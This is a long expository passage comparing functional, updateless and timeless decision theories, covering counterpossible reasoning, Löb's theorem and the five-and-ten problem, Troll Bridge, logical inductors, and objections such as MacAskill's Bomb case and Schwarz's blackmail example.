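According to the post, the guard sets the node for FDT's output on the input "guard", while the inmate's act depends on a different node, for the input "inmate". Neither node is downstream of the other, so the guard treats the inmate's act as fixed. Defecting gains her 2 points if the inmate cooperates and 4 if the inmate defects, so she defects. The inmate reasons likewise, and they end up with 0 and −1. If they had followed a policy of cooperating in either role, they would have received 4 and 3. An agent who knew the game was coming would therefore want to stop following FDT.

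According to the post, it wouldn't help if both outputs depended on some computation further upstream, because the "do" operation cuts the arrows into the node that the agent sets. She would need to set the upstream node itself, which amounts to choosing a policy. After a reader pointed out the paper's footnote, the post's author accepted that the version of FDT that chooses policies solves the problem.

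However, the original argument overlooks something. The published formula doesn't condition on the agent's role, so she should evaluate her output for "guard" as if she were equally likely to be either player. When she is the inmate, her twin is the guard, and the twin's act is also FDT's output for "guard". Each output therefore affects her whichever role she has. Averaging the two payoffs in each cell gives:

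| | Cooperate as guard | Defect as guard |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as inmate | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect as inmate | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Whether the agent is guard or inmate, cooperating is better whatever she would do in the other role. So if she follows the formula as published, she cooperates in both roles without choosing a policy.

Conversely, choosing policies doesn't help an agent who has updated on her role and cares only about her own payoff from then on. The guard would favour the policy on which guards defect and inmates cooperate, which gives her 6, and the inmate would favour the reverse, which gives her 5. Each would do her part of the policy she favours, so both would defect. The outcome in this game therefore depends on whether the agent updates on her role, not on whether she chooses policies.

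A small change to the payoffs produces the failure that the post was looking for. Suppose that anyone who cooperates alone loses three more points, so that the inmate gets −8 or the guard gets −7. The averages become:

| | Cooperate as guard | Defect as guard |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate as inmate | 3.5 | −1 |
| Defect as inmate | −1 | −0.5 |

Let *c* be the agent's probability that she would cooperate in the other role. Cooperating is worth 3.5*c* − (1 − *c*), and defecting is worth −*c* − 0.5 × (1 − *c*), so cooperating is better only if *c* is above 10%. If she is nearly certain at the start that she would defect in the other role, the published formula leads her to defect in both, for an average of −0.5. The policy version compares all four cells and selects mutual cooperation, for an average of 3.5. Before the cloning, she would give up as many as 4 points to replace the published formula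 with the policy version. An agent using the published formula can therefore prefer to abandon it, and the policy version repairs this fault.

This also settles Schwarz's question about whether an FDT agent who imagines a different recommendation in one problem may keep her recommendation in another fixed. Under the published formula she keeps it fixed, while in the policy version she chooses both together, at least for the observations her policy covers.

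### The theories side by side

The theories differ in whether the agent chooses a single action or a whole policy, whether she conditions on her observations, and how she works out what would follow from each option.

| | What she chooses | Conditions on observations? | How she evaluates "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | An action | Yes, though accounts differ on observations that result from her own output | Sets the node for her computation in a causal graph |
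| FDT, published formula | An action | No | Sets the node for her function's output in a graph of dependencies |
| FDT, policy version | A policy | No | Sets a node for her whole policy in such a graph |
| UDT1 | An action | No | Uses M, which Dai left open; he favours conditioning on a logical statement about her output |
| UDT1.1 | A policy | No | As in UDT1, but for a statement about her whole mapping |

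Most pairs of these theories give different answers to at least one of two problems. In counterfactual mugging, a TDT agent refuses to pay, while agents following the other four theories pay. An earlier version of the LessWrong article explains this difference in terms of precommitment. A UDT agent does what she would have committed herself to before observing anything, while a TDT agent does what she would commit herself to given everything she has observed.

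In Dai's problem with two copies, UDT1.1 and the policy version of FDT guarantee the $10, while UDT1 and the published version of FDT, which choose single actions, don't. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* notes that Dai suspected TDT of having the same fault as UDT1. The suspicion seems justified, since TDT also chooses single actions.

There is no known problem on which the published FDT disagrees with UDT1, or the policy version of FDT with UDT1.1. Either pair might still disagree on some problem, because FDT and UDT treat "if" differently, but this is hard to test while M has no definition. The same earlier version of the LessWrong article lists FDT's lack of Dai's repair as a difference from UDT, which is true of the published formula but not of the version that FDT's authors prefer.

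Some discussions also mention "UDT2", apparently a theory in which the agent chooses among algorithms instead of actions or policies. The descriptions are too brief to show where its choices would differ from those of UDT1.1.

### Conditioning and intervening

The remaining difference resembles the one between EDT and CDT. An FDT agent intervenes on her function's output, but Dai would prefer her to condition on it. She would treat "this program returns Y on input X" as a mathematical statement whose truth she doesn't yet know, and estimate the probability of each outcome given that the statement is true.

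Dai noticed this difference when he read Yudkowsky's outline of TDT in 2009. He described Yudkowsky's theory as a "causal" version of the idea and his own as an "evidential" one, and asked what advantage the causal version had, since his own seemed simpler. He later explained that he wanted the agent to condition on a statement about a program because an agent who conditions on "I make this decision" needs a formal account of what "I" refers to. He thought that making "I" a basic part of the agent's model of the world leads to all kinds of problems, which a statement about source code avoids.

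Conditioning doesn't give UDT all the faults of EDT, because a UDT agent doesn't update on what she sees. In XOR blackmail, an EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying is evidence that she has no termites. A UDT agent assesses her response without conditioning on the letter, so her output is no evidence about termites, and she refuses, as an FDT agent does.

Intervening has the advantage, which Yudkowsky had pointed out, that the agent can't reason backwards from her output to what must have led to it. But she needs a graph, and nobody has a general method for constructing one. Conditioning requires no graph, but it requires probabilities conditional on statements that may be logically false, and whether these can be made to work is an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't rule out conditioning, and in another footnote they write down an evidential version of FDT, in which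 the agent conditions on her function's output.

### How "FDT" came to replace "UDT"

UDT and TDT began as attempts at much the same theory. According to LessWrong, UDT was something like Dai's guess at what TDT would be, made while Yudkowsky was slow to publish the details. By 2017 Dai's theory was the more developed one, yet Yudkowsky and Soares presented theirs under a new name, functional decision theory, and mentioned Dai only as one of six authors who had explored similar ideas.

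One participant in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* dismissed the new name as a branding change. In remarks that others passed on to the discussion, Soares said that the paper avoids the name "UDT" and doesn't cite Dai much, partly because Dai doesn't endorse its focus on reasoning with causal-style graphs. Soares had tried to make the formalism general enough to allow for Dai's approach, but the two still disagreed, and the paper emphasized other things. He recalled that this was also one reason Dai declined to be a co-author. This is only Soares's recollection, and he said he didn't want to put words in Dai's mouth.

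Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, added more practical reasons for not using the name "UDT". It seemed less likely to catch on, and people had used it, with various modifiers, for many different theories. "UDT1.1" was less ambiguous but clumsy. He had also heard someone describe UDT as FDT plus a theory of anthropics, the study of how to reason about who and where one is. On that description, a UDT agent chooses among the outputs of her decision function, as an FDT agent does, but UDT also includes the claim that there are no meaningful subjective expectations about what one will experience, only decisions and the weights that guide them. A separate name for FDT lets people assess it without accepting that claim about anthropics.

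The new name spread, and Soares and Levinstein used it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. But it was also ambiguous. Bensinger said that "FDT" was meant to cover the whole family of theories like UDT. Because the paper had introduced the idea in terms familiar from CDT, some people began to use the name only for the members that most resemble CDT.

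## Reasoning about outputs the procedure does not give

An agent who follows TDT, FDT or UDT has to evaluate acts that her decision function won't return. If the function is deterministic and returns "one box", then the conditional "if it returned 'two boxes', box B would be empty" is a *counterpossible*, meaning that its antecedent is impossible. A CDT agent only has to imagine her body moving differently, which is logically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT's "main drawback" relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

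Standard logic can't determine what would happen if the procedure gave an output it doesn't give, because that assumption is contradictory and everything follows from a contradiction. The assumption supports "box B would be full" just as well as "box B would be empty". Lewis's theory of counterfactuals doesn't help either. Under that theory, a conditional is true if its second half holds in the nearest possible worlds where the assumption holds. If there are no such worlds, the conditional is true whatever its second half is.

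Yet some counterpossibles seem better than others. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of P = NP, the unproven claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If it were true, much of the internet's cryptography would fail. That conditional would still seem right even if someone proved that P and NP differ. Philosophers are still developing logics for such conditionals, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). An agent also needs a way to assign probabilities to what would follow.

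### The comparison with open conjectures

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do. Like a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true, she can treat both answers as possible. But an FDT agent facing Newcomb's problem is almost certain that she will take one box, and she must still evaluate taking two. Mathematicians do reason from assumptions they know to be false when they give a proof by contradiction, but any contradiction is enough to complete the proof. The agent needs the assumption that she takes both boxes to imply specifically that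 the opaque box is empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that she only has to answer questions like how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output, not evaluate counterpossibles in general. People already answer such questions fairly well, which is a good reason to expect workable rules of thumb. But this doesn't show what those rules approximate, since people may be imagining something possible, such as an agent with a different character. Soares and Fallenstein were more cautious. They asked which laws of logic fail when an algorithm returns something it doesn't return, and doubted whether the question is meaningful.

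### Graphs with logical nodes

FDT's published formula needs a graph only because nobody can define the operator that its developers would have preferred. They call it "true", and it would change the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where a given logical sentence holds:

**FDT with the "true" operator:** choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | true("FDT(*P*, *x*)" = *a*))

Soares and Fallenstein explain how much the person drawing the graph has to work out. She has to represent the agent's whole algorithm as one node, although it is physically a huge number of transistors or neurons. She also has to separate algorithms from the machines that run them, and recognise the agent's algorithm when an opponent runs it in another programming language or in a disguised form.

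Finding exact copies isn't enough either. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma does whatever the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs one arrow to the opponent's act from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. If mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing, the agent's options are worth:

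- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

She cooperates. If the opponent matched her only 70% of the time, defecting would be better by the same margin, so a modest error in the strength of one arrow would reverse her choice. It is even harder to draw arrows to algorithms that correlate with hers but don't refer to it, such as those of people who rely on a rough model of her.

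Experiments can reveal causal arrows. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes how an experimenter could estimate the probabilities that CDT requires. She finds agents similar to herself who face the same problem, assigns them acts at random and records what they receive. She must make the assignments from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen them. For EDT, she only needs to observe what such agents choose and receive.

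A logical arrow has no obvious corresponding experiment. If the experimenter rewrites one twin's program, only that twin's behaviour changes. If she rewrites the shared source code before the twins' programs are made from it, both twins' behaviour changes. The experiment was supposed to settle which of these edits counts as changing the agent's output, but she has to decide that before running it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe learning these dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

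Mechanised causal graphs make the decision explicit. Each ordinary variable gets a second variable, its "mechanism", which fixes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's decision is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism for the prediction, because the predictor bases her forecasts on it. EDT and CDT keep their usual formulas. If R is the agent's decision rule, FDT becomes:

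**FDT:** choose the rule *r* that maximises E(V | do(R = *r*))

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT that selects a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation.

The logical notion makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. The predictor physically responds to the agent's rule, so an ordinary causal graph already has a path from the rule to the million. The agent could have had a different rule, so supposing that she did requires no counterpossibles. She could take one box in both versions by intervening on her rule and not conditioning on what she sees.

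Much of FDT's advice about predictors doesn't depend on the logical notion, the theory's most obscure idea, but she does need it to cooperate with her twin. In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of both twins' rules, and intervening on one rule doesn't change the other. In the logical graph, the intervention changes how the code turns into behaviour wherever anyone runs it, so an arrow runs from her rule to her twin's. This arrow comes from the definition of the intervention, and someone who rejects that definition can leave the arrow out.

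### Searching for proofs

An agent that is a computer program might use logic alone instead of graphs. The agent in the "agent simulates predictor" problem looks for proofs of what each act would lead to, starting with the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein call the general method proof-based UDT. The environment is also a program, which runs the agent inside itself.

When the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma above against an exact copy of itself, it finds no proof that either act yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell it where its copies are, since any proof about the environment already covers them. However, it needs an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, which no real computer has. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best act, not to build a practical program.

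A more serious problem is that "if" means something different in logic than it does in choosing between acts. In logic, "if the agent returns this act, then it gets a million" is true whenever the agent doesn't return the act. An agent that can prove it won't return an act can therefore prove that returning it would lead to any outcome at all.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly this can go with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants only money, and it gets whatever it takes. It spends some time looking for proofs of what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but it does:

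1. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".
2. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds a proof, which shows the $5 to be better, and takes the $5.
3. S is then true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. The agent can establish all this by examining its own program, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
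5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that whenever a system can prove this about a sentence, it can prove the sentence itself. So S is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that the $10 is worthless, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent makes it by searching long enough to find the proof.

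The same mistake can arise outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives Löb's theorem from three conditions and the ability to form self-referential sentences. The first condition is that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. The second is that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The third is that every theorem counts as provable. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that meet all three conditions.

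One repair is to look for the best outcome first, as the proof-based UDT agent does. This protects the agent when it reasons about itself. Suppose it could prove that it won't perform some act. It could then prove that this act leads to the best outcome, so it would perform either that act or another with an equally good proof. If its axioms are consistent, it can't perform the act it has proved it won't perform, so it must perform the other one, which really does lead to the best outcome. If it can't rule out any of its acts, the proofs it finds are genuine.

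The protection doesn't extend to reasoning about other programs. Suppose "High", "Med" and "Low" yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent examines a program that always returns "Low". The agent may conclude that "Med" would have been best for that program, because it can prove that the program never returns "Med" and hence that "Med" would yield 3. The method also requires the agent to prove an act's exact outcome, which it often can't do if the outcome depends on chance or on other agents who are searching for proofs about the agent.

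An agent could instead consider the shortest proofs first, since it is easy to prove that taking $10 yields $10. But Demski and Garrabrant note that spurious proofs can be short too. A third repair is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent perform any act as soon as it proves that it won't. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it can never prove that it won't perform an act, which rules out spurious proofs of this kind.

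Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code and cooperate only if they can prove certain formulas. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, both programs find proofs and cooperate. This implication is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem "both cooperate" is provable, and they do cooperate. The programs needn't be copies of each other. But such a program uses only facts about what its opponent will actually do and never evaluates what would happen if it defected, so its success doesn't solve the problem of counterpossibles.

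### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Dai's preferred method is to condition on a statement about the program's output. This fails if the agent knows the statement is false, because the statement then has probability zero. The agent therefore has to be uncertain about what its own program returns. This is a case of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows.

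A logical inductor provides such probabilities by working like a betting market on mathematical claims. The traders are simple programs, and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders that bet badly lose their money and, with it, their influence on prices.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem returns in such a market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and next to nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet was accurate, and its second is void because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses nothing, so it can repeat these bets indefinitely.

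A commenter replied that this particular example does not arise if the inductor immediately assigns probability 1 to anything it has proved. But people want logical inductors mainly for problems where such proofs are infeasible.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally tries each act at random. It then discovers that the $10 is worth $10. Exploring can be disastrous if some acts are very harmful, and it also misleads the agent when its reward depends on a prediction. Suppose the agent gets a little more for taking the $10 but a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so she can't foresee when it will explore. When the agent takes the $10 at random, it gains the extra money without changing the forecast. It learns to take the $10 nearly always, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent loses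 the large reward.

An agent that conditions on its output chooses as a CDT agent would. This is expected, because acting at random in a way no predictor can foresee is the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues prescribe for measuring causal effects.

A more powerful predictor could foresee the exploration, but the agent can still learn a worse policy. Suppose the agent knows whether a bit is 0 or 1 and the predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1. But when the bit is 0, the large reward isn't available, and when it is 1, the agent can't affect what it would have done on 0. It therefore learns to take the $10 every time. Poker players face a similar problem, since they do better if the way they play weak hands makes their strong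 hands harder to read.

An ordinary updateless agent chooses using the prior she had before learning the bit, but a logical inductor has no such prior to go back to. Demski's partial substitute is to choose a policy using an inductor's early beliefs. With exploration, this method also solves the five-and-ten problem, but it fails in Troll Bridge.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski presents the problem more generally, drawing on results by Sam Eisenstat. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for any "dumb reason", whether a random experiment or a flaw in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying put 0.

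For an agent that relies on proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Such an agent understandably doesn't cross, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. Strangely, it also proves that crossing would lead to an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

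An agent that uses probabilities ought to do better, since it can weigh a small risk against a large gain. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute. It also follows a form of the chicken rule, so it crosses if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it does what has the higher expected utility, and stays put if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent can then reason as follows:

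1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose I cross.
2. I would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so I can't have crossed because it looked better. I must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, it is true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing yields −10.

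The agent stays put, and would do so even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001. In that case, an agent that simply gave the bridge a 99% chance of being safe would value crossing at about 9.9, but this agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion.

Experience doesn't help either. Demski reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time but stop once it finds the proof. Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works for logical inductors, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money always favored crossing. Demski expected such a trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, but agreed that someone should check.

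Demski thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Like the lesion, inconsistent axioms would cause both the agent's act and the harm. The agent avoids the act because it treats acting as evidence that its axioms are inconsistent.

An FDT agent with a suitable graph would presumably cross. The graph has no arrow from her output to the consistency of arithmetic, so when she sets her output to "cross", she keeps her low probability that anything is wrong with her logic. This is an advantage of intervening over conditioning. But whoever draws the graph must already know that the consistency of arithmetic doesn't depend on the agent's choice, and TDT didn't supply that kind of knowledge in Drescher's problem with the digit of pi.

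One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski replied that a chess player shouldn't reject a move on the grounds that only a bad player would make it and a bad player would go on to lose. She can't know the move is bad until she has worked out its consequences without assuming that she plays badly. This reply is especially convincing for the probabilistic agent, which has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish.

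One could also object that the problem is unfair, because the troll cares how the agent reached its decision and not just what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold a theory responsible for losses of that kind. The objection excuses the agent's poor result but not its false belief that the bridge would fall if it crossed. The bridge would have held if the agent had crossed because crossing looked better.

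Demski describes a "catch-22" in which agents need something like the chicken rule or exploration to avoid spurious proofs, but the troll can exploit these devices. He suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals may solve the problem, or that Troll Bridge may be too hard and agents will have to accept that.

### Environments that respond to a policy

Löb's theorem makes it hard for agents that act only on proofs to trust successors that reason as they do, and using probabilities does remove this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their decision theory over time, and it considers several versions of UDT. But an agent could keep its decision theory and still refuse to cross the bridge.

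Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents too small to model their whole environment. An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent carries their value forward as a fixed amount, so that its later choices agree with its original plan.

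Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this type and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the other. The agent picks a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy *α* reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's average payoff is therefore

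10 × [*p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*)] + (1 − *p*)

Raising *p* increases this whenever 10 × (2*α* − 1) is greater than 1, so one-boxing is better if *α* is above 0.55. In the simulations, the agent consistently found the best policy on both sides of this threshold.

The calculation contains no counterpossible, because the prediction is a function of the policy and the agent can compute the result for any policy. But the programmers gave the agent that function, along with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that "there is nothing to be learned" in this setting. Since the agent knows the whole structure, its worst-case reasoning also has no effect, and any method that compared policies with the same formula would get the same answer.

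An agent would face a harder task if it had to discover from experience that something was reading its policy. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others about agents that learn the value of each act in environments like Newcomb's problem. Such agents can settle only on policies that still look best when the agent assumes it is following them, and the most rewarding policy may not be among these.

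## Objections to disregarding what one has observed

Under both FDT and UDT, an agent may accept an outcome she can see is terrible, for the sake of possibilities she knows are not real. Many philosophers think this would be reason enough to reject both theories even if someone produced a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

### Bomb

The best-known example, Bomb, comes from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. In the left box she sees a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation predicted that she would take the right one. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying that the agent was predicted to take the right box.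 The agent is the last person in the universe, enjoys her life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. An agent who took the left box only when it held a bomb would falsify every prediction, so no predictor could be reliable about her. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. The agent's response to a bomb would then not influence the prediction, and she could take the right box under FDT or UDT, as one commenter on MacAskill's critique observed. The blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

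With that stipulation, an FDT agent compares two outputs for the input "bomb in the left box". Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. The expected losses are:

- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*
- Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

The left box is better unless *D* exceeds $10²⁶. If *D* is $10 million, the left box costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average, so she takes it and burns to death. A UDT agent does the same, while CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live.

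A TDT agent takes the right-hand box if she treats the bomb's presence as fixed while she compares outputs. If she treats it as a consequence of her output, she can't settle on either box, for the same reason that she wavered when facing an imperfect blackmailer.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill thinks this advice is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends, and that it breaks a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility to make that choice. One could object that a good reasoner is never completely certain, but MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would support his objection just as well.

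Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than the principle behind two-boxing, which Schwarz formulates in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* as "Could-Have-Done-Better". This says that you should not choose an act if you know it would make you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Someone who takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem violates Could-Have-Done-Better, because she knows that taking both would bring her $1,000 more. But she doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, since she doesn't know what the opaque box contains. A follower of EDT can therefore accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still take one box, so FDT's defenders can't dismiss it as presupposing CDT, as they did with the dominance argument.

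Defenders of these theories can reply that Guaranteed Payoffs has unwelcome consequences. A selfish hitchhiker who has reached the city knows what paying the driver will cost her and that it will bring her nothing, so the principle forbids her to pay. It also forbids leaving the thousand dollars when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Anyone who thinks she should pay the driver for purely selfish reasons has therefore already rejected Guaranteed Payoffs, even without considering the Bomb case. MacAskill would say that it is right to be the sort of person who pays, but wrong to pay.

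Principles for single acts can also conflict with principles for plans. Schwarz reports Arif Ahmed's argument that whatever supports Could-Have-Done-Better also supports a counterpart principle for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. So followers of CDT, like followers of FDT, have to give up a principle that sounds obvious.

### Judging the choice by the prior

Demski replies to MacAskill that taking the left box is best according to the probabilities that define the problem. An agent disposed to take it has odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour of saving $100. If she sees a bomb, her complaint is like that of a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He thinks we should judge agents by how well they cope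 with the construction as a whole. Bomb is the same problem as a plain choice between burning and paying $100 for a CDT or EDT agent, but a very different problem for an FDT agent.

This is plainly right as a claim about policies, since people routinely run much greater risks of death to save $100, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop. But a gambler who has lost usually has no choice left to make, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still walk away. A closer comparison would be a gambler who has lost but can leave without paying and will never suffer for it. The two sides disagree about whether she should pay.

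The agent also cannot keep the policy and make an exception for the one case where it fails. The predictor forecasts what she will do on seeing a bomb, so if she would make the exception, she will almost certainly find a bomb. Someone who accepts this can still decide that the exception is worth the $100 it costs.

Demski also says that FDT gives the bomb only a trillion-trillionth of the weight in choosing a strategy, because the problem makes the situation that improbable. With a perfect predictor, the situation couldn't arise for an agent who would take the left box. This helps explain why FDT performs well on average, but it does not help an agent who is looking at the bomb, because for her the improbable situation has already occurred.

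The improbability is a reason to be careful with our intuitions. One commenter thought that someone who sees the bomb has probably been misinformed about the predictor, and should take the right box. An FDT agent can agree. Suppose she assigns a prior probability of *π* to there being a bomb whatever she would do. Taking the left box then costs about *π* × *D*. If *D* is $10 million, the right box is better whenever *π* is above one in 100,000. Any realistic agent would doubt such a story more than that, so FDT would usually lead her to take the right box. MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubt, but readers who are horrified by taking the left box may not have fully accepted the stipulation.

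One recent defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), relies on the subjunctive dependence between the agent's choice and the prediction. That dependence explains why the left box would probably have been empty if the agent's output had been "left". A critic can accept that and still ask why it should matter to someone who can see that the box isn't empty.

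*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* instead presents FDT as "commitment theory", whose followers make one "great commitment" to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do in advance. In the paper's version of the hitchhiker case, the rescued traveller wishes he could keep his money and finds paying "obviously irrational", but pays because of the kind of person he has become. This is easier to believe than the claim that burning to death is the rational choice. However, accepting this view means conceding most of what MacAskill wanted, and it gives someone who hasn't made the commitment no reason to take the left box.

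Defenders often add that agents who update are inconsistent over time. A reader of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) disputed this. Under sophisticated choice, a standard theory in philosophy, an agent predicts what she will later want to do and makes only plans she expects to carry out. She refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, but she never planned to pay, so she hasn't broken any plan. Dai replied that before the toss she would still rewrite herself, if she could, into an agent who pays. The complaint against her is therefore that she doesn't endorse her own way of choosing. This is a separate fault from inconsistency, and some causal decision theorists are willing to accept it.

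### Agents who care only about themselves

Another defence is that the agent doesn't know the bomb is real. The predictor simulated her, and if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. A defender of FDT replied similarly to Schwarz about blackmail, saying that someone who refuses to pay is probably only a hypothetical version of herself. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

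For some agents, the possibility of being a simulation makes the right box more attractive. A commenter on MacAskill's critique considers someone who is "indexically" selfish, meaning she cares about whichever person she turns out to be. Like the selfish agent who might be a simulation in Newcomb's problem, she should choose as if she were real, which here means taking the right box. But a UDT agent can't have such values, because she assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't mark any person as "me". She can care more about the real person than about the simulation, but she can't change whom she cares about when she learns which one she is.

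Another participant objected that even this selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to commit to taking the left box. The first commenter agreed but didn't see how to fault her for taking the right box if she hadn't committed. He thought the limitation was harmless for artificial agents, since there seems to be no reason to give them selfish values of this kind. It is a more serious problem for a theory of human choice, because many people do seem to have such values. He presumed that the same point applies to FDT.

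### A one-dollar blackmailer and an unhappy son

Schwarz's own example against FDT involves blackmail. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT favours refusing because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is not one of your options.

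FDT's advice about a demand for $1 depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that she blackmails everyone who would pay. By the calculation for mechanical blackmail, refusing is better only if she mistakenly blackmails fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. For a demand of $1,000, the limit was one in a thousand. So the smaller the demand, the more accurate the blackmailer must be before an FDT agent refuses it, and the agent would pay $1 to any ordinary blackmailer.

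Schwarz has a further objection to how FDT evaluates refusal. Refusing scores well here because of scenarios where no blackmailer appears and the agent therefore doesn't refuse anything, yet one would expect an act's value to depend on what happens if the agent performs it. He concludes that FDT can't be a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen if one acted differently. An FDT agent has to evaluate an output of her decision function, which may have effects even when she never performs the corresponding act. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, but it means they aren't simply offering a better account of "if I were to refuse".

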